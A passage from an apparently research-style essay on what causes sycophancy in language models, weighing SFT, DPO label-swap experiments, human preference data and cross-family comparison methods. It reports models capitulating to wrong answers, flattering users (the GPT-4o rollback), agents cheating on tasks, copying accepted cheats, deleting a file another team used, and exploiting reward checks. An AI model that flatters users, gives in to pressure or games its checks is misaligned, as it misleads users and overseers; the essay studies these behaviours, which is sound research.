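| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
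| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The SFT score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned score in every row. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The 92% figure is a ratio of two scores, so it can't be used to conclude that pretraining and SFT cause at least 92% of sycophancy.

The ratio is lowest for Tülu 3 on opinions, where the SFT score of 84.8 is 92% of the preference-tuned score of 92.0. The base model already had 78% of the preference-tuned score, and a model that answered at random would have 54%. Measured from the base model, SFT added 12.7 points and DPO added 7.2, so DPO contributed 36% of the rise, although the ratio seems to leave it only 8%. The 36% applies only to DPO on this particular SFT model. For SmolLM3 on factual questions, the ratio is 111%, so it can't be read as a share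 of the final score.

The base models' sycophancy scores on factual questions may also be too high. Yang and colleagues gave these models a transcript that contained the question, the first answer and the user's rebuttal, and ended with "Revised Answer:". A model that continues text will tend to follow those words with a different answer. OLMo 3's base model switched to a wrong answer in 78.4% of cases. If half of the scored rebuttals came after the answer, the model must have switched in at least 57% of those cases, even if it switched in all the others. That is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely give in.

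The measured effect of SFT also depends on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of training on reasoning between pretraining and SFT, and its sycophancy score on factual questions after that stage was 24.5%. SFT lowered sycophancy by 12.5 points compared with the base model, but raised it by 28.9 points compared with the checkpoint just before SFT.

The best evidence that SFT is a source of sycophancy comes from the advice test, where scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint in all three families. The base models again had a different prompt format, and only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent enough to count, so the size of the rise is uncertain. But the SFT models clearly validated users far more often than people do. For example, after SFT, OLMo 3 validated the user in 84% of its responses to open-ended advice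 questions, compared with 19% of responses from a crowd of people. Some of that validation may be appropriate, since the test doesn't require the user to be wrong.

The averages in the table also omit some changes at the DPO stage, because Yang and colleagues included only four of the seven measures. One part of the advice test uses Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised the share of responses to these posts that avoided direct guidance by 18.1 percentage points for OLMo 3 and 15.7 points for Tülu 3. The averages also omit a large change in the other direction, a 17.2-point fall in how often OLMo 3 accepted the writer's assumptions.

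Yang and colleagues also cite the volume of training data as evidence. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference tuning, and both kinds of data scored about the same on an activation direction for sycophancy. That comparison is a poor way to predict DPO's effect, because DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones on that direction in all three model families, yet preference tuning lowered sycophancy on factual questions in two of them.

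### Swapping the models that write the pairs

Blank and colleagues measured capitulation with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," without suggesting another answer. On average, OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage. After DPO, the rate ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the wording of the objection.

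To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with different data. Almost half of OLMo 3's official pairs take the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger Qwen model gave in to 13.6% of objections and the smaller one to 0.6%. After DPO on only these pairs, the model gave in to 35% of objections according to the paper's main text and 38.1% according to its detailed results. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts, responses and method, so the labels caused the difference.

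Reversing the labels also reverses the preference on every other difference between the two Qwen models, including quality. The reversed model's accuracy on the full set of questions was 39.3%, compared with 56.3% before DPO, partly because it wrote long answers that ran into the length limit. The experiment shows that the choice between the two Qwen models matters a great deal, but not which of their many differences the tuned model learned from.

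Blank and colleagues had nine models from three families answer the same prompts, then trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of these models. They compared how often each student gave in with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses gave in. This log ratio explained 76% of the variance between students. Using a ratio follows from DPO, whose ideal solution depends on how much likelier a response is to come from the chosen model than from the rejected one. This dependence also explains how a student can give in far more often than either model whose responses it was trained on.

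Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so the ratio could be a proxy for a difference in ability. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Chosen writer's rate | Rejected writer's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
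| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |

In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses made the student more sycophantic. This supports the explanation by Blank and colleagues. In the Qwen3 pairs, however, choosing the responses of the 14B model, which is slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, doubled the student's rate. The two Llama models have nearly equal rates, but the student's rate still rose by 9 points. Ability, or something that goes with it, also seems to matter. Pairs of writers with equal ability but different rates of capitulation would test this better than more pairs from the same families.

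The training method also affects the rate. SFT on the chosen responses from the official DPO data raised it from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of the rise under DPO. Six other methods that use both the chosen and the rejected responses reached between 32.4% and 44.5%. Two of these figures are unreliable because the models often failed to give a readable answer, but the other four support the conclusion that training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses adds to the effect. The SFT run used a learning rate five times that of DPO, so a low learning rate is unlikely to explain its smaller rise.

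Blank and colleagues found no examples of capitulation in the official pairs. Only 4% of the pairs involve a conversation of several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of them. When a language model judged all the pairs, the chosen and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often. When only one response endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. So DPO made the model give in more even though the labels mostly favored correcting false beliefs.

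This counts against the simplest version of the older explanation, that the labels reward agreement and so the model learns to agree. It doesn't refute the theory by Shapira and colleagues, which links labels to reward one prompt at a time and doesn't predict how preferences carry over from one kind of prompt to another. A reward learned from ordinary requests could still favor giving in when a user disputes a quiz answer.

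The effect grew with the number of pairs. DPO on 10,000 random Qwen3 pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 14.3%, and it took 75,000 pairs to come close to the official checkpoint. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution tool ranked as most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

In a second test, on Tülu 3, the official DPO stage lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues then repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, but with response pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and the rate rose to 27.0%. DPO can therefore make the same model more or less likely to give in, depending on the response pairs.

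### When the user names a wrong answer

Every rebuttal in the factual test by Yang and colleagues names a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues based their main results on 11 objections that don't name one, but they also tried six that do, such as "But isn't the answer" followed by the letter of a wrong option.

| Model | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
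| OLMo 3 after official DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO with reversed labels | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on Qwen3 pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

The difference between the two groups mostly disappears in the right-hand column. OLMo 3 gave in almost every time after SFT, so DPO could hardly raise the rate further. In Tülu 3, the Qwen3 pairs more than doubled capitulation to objections without an answer but lowered it for objections with one. Blank and colleagues say that the second set of objections does not affect their conclusions, because the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. That may be true across all 49 models, but it is not true of these comparisons, on which their main conclusions rest.

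The model with reversed labels shows how misleading one test can be. It rarely gave in to pressure in the left-hand column, but it accepted a wrong answer more than four times out of five when the user supplied one. A developer who used only the first set of objections might release it as a solution to sycophancy.

The two groups also selected questions differently. Blank and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions for every model, drawn from the 7% of the full set that all 49 models answered correctly. These questions are easy, so the results may not extend to harder ones. Yang and colleagues tested each checkpoint on the questions it had answered correctly, so the questions can differ between checkpoints.

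Suppose a model gives in on 50% of the easy questions it answers correctly and 80% of the hard ones. Before DPO it answers 300 easy and 100 hard questions correctly, so its overall rate of giving in is 57.5%. If the only effect of DPO is that the model answers another 100 hard questions correctly, the rate rises to 62%. This 4.5-point rise exceeds the 3.3 points that Yang and colleagues measured for OLMo 3 at that stage. Reporting the rate only for questions that both checkpoints answered correctly would remove this effect.

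### Human labels, judges and user profiles

Neither of these studies directly tests whether training on human preferences makes models sycophantic. OLMo 3's preference labels came from a GPT judge or from a rule that always preferred the larger Qwen model's response. A GPT judge also labeled Tülu 3's preference pairs, and SmolLM3 used versions of the Tülu 3 data. Even a large effect of human preferences on sycophancy could easily go undetected in these preference stages.

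Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's actual choices between responses in three datasets. A language model rated how far each response went along with the user, and the researchers compared the preferred response's rating with the alternative's.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
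| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

They describe the preference for agreement as weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception. People there preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when the user made a wrong moral claim and by 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries, the preference for the more agreeable response to wrong moral claims was −2.3 points. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the contrast can't be attributed to the labelers alone.

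A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect after training, so its size is a poor measure of what a model would learn from it. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons that were not ties. By the formula from the label-shuffling example, with $\beta = 0.1$, ideal DPO on a pair of responses with that split would multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by about 35. For Community Alignment the factor would be 2.7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, and these figures do not predict the result of doing so, because real training falls short of this ideal and agreeable responses differ from others in many ways.

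They did vary the instructions for an automated judge while keeping the prompts and training method the same. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using a judge that rewarded either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the judges that emphasized a value and 36.9% with the opposite ones, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was positive for all 20 values and had grown steadily during training.

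The cause is clear here because only the judge's instructions differed within each pair. Some of those instructions were nearly explicit requests for sycophancy, such as the one for social harmony, which favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also picked the 20 values because those values seemed likely to favor sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

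Their last experiment changed only the context. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the increase depended on the match between profile and question. When 32,000 tokens of mathematics and science separated the profile from the question, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added context.

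The gaps of 6.97 and 2.95 come from experiments too different to show whether profiles matter more than judges. The first is an average over 14 finished models, and the second comes from one small model after a short training run with selected instructions. Longer training might have widened the second gap. The profile experiment also can't show why the models respond to profiles as they do, because it didn't change their weights.

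### What the studies support together

These results rule out a single cause. The opinion and advice scores were already high after SFT, so the preference stage can't be the only source of those behaviors. But preference pairs can greatly increase capitulation to an objection that names no answer, as the swapped data did in two model families, or reduce it, as Tülu 3's official pairs did. It is therefore too general to say that preference tuning does or doesn't cause sycophancy in these models.

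The role of human preferences is more uncertain. People somewhat prefer agreeable responses, and Shapira and colleagues show how such a preference could grow during RLHF, but none of the four studies trained matched models with and without that preference. A high score after SFT does not rule out human preferences as a cause, because language models wrote much of the SFT data. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, those models had gone through preference tuning, so people's liking for agreement may have reached the new models through the SFT data.

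### The final stage of OLMo 3

One disagreement remains even after we allow for the different tests. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation was stable during OLMo 3's final reinforcement-learning stage, which follows preference tuning, rising by 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues found that agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in the same stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%, the largest change in that measure at any stage. The score on advice fell by 1.1 points.

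The opinion result is unlikely to be sampling noise, since repeated tests of the same checkpoint differed by less than a point. Yang and colleagues discarded answers without a clear stance, but the number of remaining answers varied by less than 2%, so this can't explain the jump either. The jump could be a real change that affects opinions much more than quiz answers. One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is the reward for general chat, where Qwen3 32B graded many of the responses. If it gave higher scores to responses that matched the user's views, training would have rewarded agreement on questions with no correct answer to check.

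The test would start from several copies of OLMo 3's public DPO checkpoint. Some would go through the final stage as Ai2 ran it, and others through a version with the same number of updates that replaces the graded general chat with tasks that have checkable answers. If opinion agreement rises only in the first group, the chat is responsible, but if it rises in both, the cause is something else in the stage. About four runs per group should be enough to detect a change of 11.7 points, even if results vary between training runs as much as they did for the Greek reasoning models, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

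Settling the wider dispute takes a larger experiment, because it has to separate who writes the responses from who labels them. One model would write all the responses, so that no label could simply favor the better writer. Copies of the same SFT checkpoint would then train with DPO on these pairs, with one of three sets of labels:

- choices made by people
- choices made by an AI judge
- random choices

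Each resulting model would go through both versions of the final stage, and the experimenters would also test it before that stage. If training on human preferences causes sycophancy, the models trained on human labels should become more sycophantic than those trained on random labels. If the models trained on an AI judge's labels change just as much, the preference for agreement isn't unique to people. Another set of pairs, from two writers who are equally able but differ in how often they give in, would show whether DPO passes on the writers' own sycophancy.

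Researchers should run all the tests in this section on every model, using the same questions, with objections that name an answer and objections that don't. They should also include a follow-up that applies no pressure, because without it a model that changes its answers at random would appear sycophantic. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes such a control in its tests of 741 checkpoints, where the user's second message sometimes opens with a neutral line instead of an opinion or a challenge.

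## What comparisons between model families can show

Outsiders can't run experiments like the OLMo 3 ones on Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they can send the same questions to models from several families (a family shares a developer and usually much of its training) and compare the answers. Suppose one company's assistant mocks users in 5% of responses and another's in 25%, and only the second company uses DPO. This doesn't show that DPO caused the gap, because assistants from different companies usually differ in many other ways, any of which could explain it.

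### Five comparisons, from weakest to strongest

Chat models from different companies can differ in pretraining text, size, tuning data, training method, system prompt and sampling settings. A difference in how much mockery two of these models produce helps a customer choose between them, but it gives almost no information about what caused the difference.

Successive versions of a model from one company probably have more in common than models from different companies, though a new version may still have a new base model, new data and a new system prompt. Companies often make claims about how a new version compares with the last. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor," it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. That claim is about test results, so the company can make it without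 knowing what caused the improvement.

Differences between versions can also be too small to interpret. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Even if all the runs were independent, the 2.7-point drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the rates show no clear trend.

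Comparing a base model with its tuned version holds pretraining fixed, but any difference between them still combines the effects of every tuning stage and often of a change in prompt format. In Maczan's comparison of disclaimers, the prompt format accounted for 17 points of the 41-point difference.

Comparing two models tuned from the same base model can narrow down the source of a difference in behavior. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Ai2's Tülu 3 8B both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. If one jokes more than the other under the same system prompt, the difference arose during tuning. But Meta and Ai2 used different data and training procedures, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data from those of method.

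Matched retraining, in which one team trains copies of a checkpoint and changes a single factor, is the strongest of the five. Li used one code base for every method, so two preference-training runs at the same size differed only in the loss. But a matched study can also include unmatched comparisons. Li ranks model size first among the influences on math accuracy, at about 50 points, and the loss function last, at about 1 point. The loss comparison comes from Li's own training runs, but most of the size difference was already present in the starting checkpoints, so the figure for size includes the effects of any differences in their earlier training.

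| Comparison | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models from different companies | One product mocks users more on this test | DPO, or any other part of training, caused the gap |
| Successive versions from one company | Mockery changed between releases | A particular change to the training caused it |
| Base against tuned, same prompt format | Tuning as a whole changed the rate | SFT, rather than a later stage, caused the change |
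| Two tunings of one base, same prompt | The difference arose during tuning | The data mattered more than the method |
| Matched retraining | The chosen factor had this effect from this checkpoint | The effect will be the same in other families |
| Different prompts on one fixed model | The prompt had this effect in this model | A particular part of training made the model respond this way |

All of these claims also require enough test prompts, and claims about training require enough training runs.

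### Why prompts are easier to test than training

Anyone who can send messages to a closed model can randomly assign system prompts to questions. The weights stay the same, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the company trained them. Repeating the test on ten families gives ten estimates of the prompt's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this method in the earlier experiment that added user profiles to 14 models. Estimating the effect of training data requires a model trained on different data, and for a closed model only the company can produce one.

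*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, for 1,518 runs in total, so one extra case of cheating in a model's 23 runs under a prompt raised its rate by 4.3 points. The overall drop is good evidence that the instructions work on average, but the increases in individual models could be noise.

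In a larger experiment, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what 20,111 agents running on six frontier models could see of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In other experiments that changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled accepted, and most copied one labeled rejected. The same models can therefore have very different cheating rates depending on their context, so it is risky to treat one measured rate as a fixed product of training.

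Outsiders generally can't retrain closed models, but some companies sell a service that lets customers tune them. Tan and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 this way, on their own data, for the inoculation experiments. Customers can use such a service to measure the effect of an added training stage, but they can't remove or replace earlier stages.

### From Llama 2-Chat to Llama 3

Comparing Llama 2-Chat with the tuned Llama 3 models can't isolate the effect of the tuning method, because the models also differ in other ways, including their training data. Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat (2023) with SFT, rejection sampling and PPO, and the Llama 3 models (2024) with rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. If a researcher found that Llama 3 mocks users less, the comparison alone wouldn't show that the switch from PPO to DPO was the reason.

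Meta had also increased the pretraining text from about 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion and collected new tuning data. Let $b_0$, $d_0$ and $m_0$ stand for the base model, tuning data and method of Llama 2-Chat, and $b_1$, $d_1$ and $m_1$ for those of Llama 3. With the system prompt held fixed, the observed difference is

$$Y(d_1,m_1,b_1)-Y(d_0,m_0,b_0) = \underbrace{Y(d_1,m_1,b_1)-Y(d_1,m_0,b_1)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{Y(d_1,m_0,b_1)-Y(d_0,m_0,b_1)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{Y(d_0,m_0,b_1)-Y(d_0,m_0,b_0)}_{\text{base model}}.$$

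The researcher can measure only the two terms on the left. Measuring the method effect would require a version of Llama 3 trained on Meta's new data with the old method, and Meta has released neither such a model nor the data to make one. An outsider could train the Llama 3 base model on public data, once with PPO and once with DPO. That would be a sound test of the two methods on that model and data, but it would not establish why Meta's two releases differ.

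Calling one release the PPO model and the other the DPO model also leaves out the rejection sampling used in both. If rejection sampling caused most of the joking in each, both labels would omit the main cause.

### Factors that always vary together

A researcher might hope to solve this problem by collecting more families and running a regression. Imagine 20 families, ten of which used PPO on preference pairs labeled by people, while the other ten used DPO on synthetic pairs. The first group mocks users in 20% of responses and the second in 30%. Let $D$ be 1 for DPO and 0 for PPO, and let $S$ be 1 for synthetic pairs and 0 for human ones. The regression is

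$$Y = a + bD + cS + \text{error}.$$

Because $D$ equals $S$ in every family, this reduces to $Y = a + (b+c)D + \text{error}$. The data determine only the sum $b+c$, which is 10 points. DPO could add 10 points and synthetic pairs none, or the reverse, or DPO could add 25 while synthetic pairs take away 15. All of these fit the data equally well, and adding more families with the same two recipes would not separate the two effects.

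One family with a different recipe makes the calculation possible but not very reliable. Suppose one of the DPO families had used human pairs and had a rate of 27%. If there is no interaction, the estimated effects are 7 points for DPO and 3 for synthetic pairs. But the 7 points come from comparing a single family with the ten PPO families. If the rates of families with the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, for whatever reason, such as different base models, the standard error of that estimate is about 5.2 points, which puts an effect of zero well within the margin of error.

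Regression software will often return coefficients even when two factors have identical columns, by silently dropping one column or by adding a penalty that splits the effect between them. A researcher should therefore count how many model families have each combination of factors before fitting the regression. Empty combinations show which effects the regression can't separate without further assumptions.

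### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of the 20 models tested cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

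| Model | Company | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is far too wide to be explained by sampling noise. Smaller gaps could be noise, because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Five repeats make the result for each scenario more reliable, but they don't add new kinds of task.

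The rates are useful to anyone choosing an agent for similar work, but they are very weak evidence about training. The two Google models, at 8.0% and 62.8%, are 54.8 points apart, almost as far apart as the best and worst models in the test. Google trained both, so its being the developer can't explain the gap. The two models belong to different generations, and anything from the base model to the reward could have changed between them. Anthropic's two Opus models differ by 10 points, and the older one cheated more than Gemini 4 Neon did.

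A low cheating rate does not mean that a company's training is better in general. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. An explanation based on one company's better safety training would have to account for the rankings on both cheating and prompt injection.

Several kinds of training could produce a low cheating rate. A company might have used tasks whose checks were hard to fool, penalized cheating directly, or filtered cheating out of its SFT data. The company could test each of these by retraining an earlier checkpoint with and without it. Even a partial experiment would be better evidence about the cause than adding 20 more finished models to the ranking.

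CyberScoop, covering the AISI tests, reports that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability and that researchers therefore blame training and alignment techniques. They may well be right, but ruling out capability leaves other possible causes, including the pretraining text, the instructions and the software through which an agent acts.

### Families are not independent observations

Suppose five companies use DPO to train their models on responses from the same sarcastic teacher model, and all five models are sarcastic. This is closer to one confirmation that DPO causes sarcasm than to five, because the teacher's responses could explain the sarcasm in every model.

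Sharing of this kind is common, as with the GPT judges and preference data behind OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its SFT responses as written by "humans or existing models," without naming the models. Training on another model's responses (distillation) can pass on a habit. The Llama teachers described earlier shifted an OLMo student's opinions even through answers to mathematics problems.

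If each pair of families has correlation $\rho$ in the behavior, the variance of the average over $n$ families is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

is the number of independent families that would give an equally precise average. Ten families with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The usual regression treats them as ten and reports an interval that is much too narrow.

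Nobody outside the companies knows the real correlation between families, and it will differ between behaviors. For example, two families might share their training data for mathematics but have entirely different data for humor. Researchers can check how much shared sources matter by listing each family's known teachers, judges and datasets, then repeating the analysis with all the families that share a source treated as one group. If the result depends on a single group, it is evidence only about that group.

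### Grouping models by their base

When many public models are tuned from a few base models, a researcher can treat the base model as a confounder, as Jin and colleagues (2025) did in studying benchmark scores. Suppose models tuned from base A rarely produce mockery, models tuned from base B often do, and DPO is more popular among people who tune base B. DPO could then appear to increase mockery even if it has no effect.

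| Base model | PPO models | PPO mockery | DPO models | DPO mockery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 8 | 32% |
| All models | 10 | 14% | 10 | 28% |

In the bottom row, the DPO models mock users 14 points more often. Within each base model, the difference is only 2 points, and the other 12 come from the uneven mix of bases. Comparing models within each base is much better, but it requires that both methods were used on the same base, and it doesn't remove differences in tuning data. The models must also start from the same checkpoint, not just from checkpoints with similar scores.

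### Training every model before the test

One base model may also do better than another on a multiple-choice test because its pretraining happened to include more multiple-choice questions. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing, so that all of them have been trained on the format.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models pretrained with and without a filter that removed text about biological hazards. The filtered model did worse on multiple-choice questions about such hazards, possibly because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers tuned both models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from another test. The filtered model still did significantly worse, so unfamiliarity with the format is an unlikely explanation.

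The results of this remedy depend on the training examples chosen. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that SFT on different reasoning datasets can give the same base model substantially different scores, so the ranking of models may depend on the dataset. Even a test's official training set may be a poor match. MMLU's training set consists mostly of reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper instead proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set.

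Extra tuning on shared data can also remove the difference in character that a researcher wants to explain. If one assistant is more sarcastic than another, SFT on the same 10,000 polite replies may make both polite. The method is more useful for comparing base models or for testing whether a gap in accuracy comes from format. A researcher studying sarcasm should report its rate in each model before and after the shared tuning.

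### Replication and the case of "Spurious Rewards"

Repeating a matched training experiment on several model families tests whether its result is specific to one of them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, using the same tuning and scoring procedure on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 3 7B Instruct. In all three, harmful behavior learned on one subject spread readily to other subjects within the same kind of task, but much less to other kinds of task.

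The same training can also have different results in different model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes SFT on examples of cheating in coding problems. Afterward, both Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A team that tested only Qwen might have concluded that such examples teach a model how to cheat but do little to make it cheat unasked.

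The best-known warning comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with RLVR but replaced the correctness reward with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, reports that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

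The random-reward control showed how much of the rise didn't require correct rewards, but comparison with other model families showed that this result was far from universal.

It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, because they reward good and bad responses equally often, so the pushes on the weights should cancel out on average. One proposed explanation is the clipping in GRPO. Suppose the limit on changes to a token's probability is 20%, and a token starts with a probability of 0.9. Clipping stops downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72, but it never stops upward pushes, because their limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Over many random rewards, tokens that were already likely can become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics, so strengthening that habit could raise its score.

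A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that uninformative rewards switch such a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination in its own experiments, because its training datasets don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. This check and the reconstruction result can both be right, because the check covers the questions used for reinforcement learning, not the test questions.

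The clipping explanation is also disputed. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and observed gains in models outside the Qwen family. The review describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more direct evidence that results depend on the starting point. When two checkpoints trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. In another test, which used prompts made of random tokens, adding a one-line instruction to solve a math problem sharply changed the result of training.

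The effect does not occur in all Qwen models, since random rewards made Qwen3-4B-Base much less accurate in Chaudhry's counting experiment. Replication is therefore most informative when the model families have different pretraining data and the test is newer than all the models. Replicating the result on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math would be less informative because they would share most of the features that made the original result misleading.

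### The GPT-4o rollback

Companies can sometimes supply information that no outside comparison could. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25, 2025. Late on April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began returning to the earlier model.

OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt line outsiders first blamed for ChatGPT's flattery wasn't the cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduced two prompts that another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe," and the new one told it to avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee had also written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison later added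 a correction citing OpenAI's confirmation and other observers' reports that the line about the user's vibe had been in the prompt for much longer.

The prompt change still seems to have helped, as OpenAI says it relieved much of the problem before the rollback. But an instruction against flattery can reduce flattery whatever caused it, so the new prompt's success was weak evidence that the old prompt was to blame. The rollback then changed the weights, so anyone who compared ChatGPT on Saturday with ChatGPT on Wednesday would have seen the combined effect of the new prompt and the rollback.

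OpenAI later attributed the sycophancy to the training. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the goblins, outsiders could not have discovered such a reward by testing the finished model.

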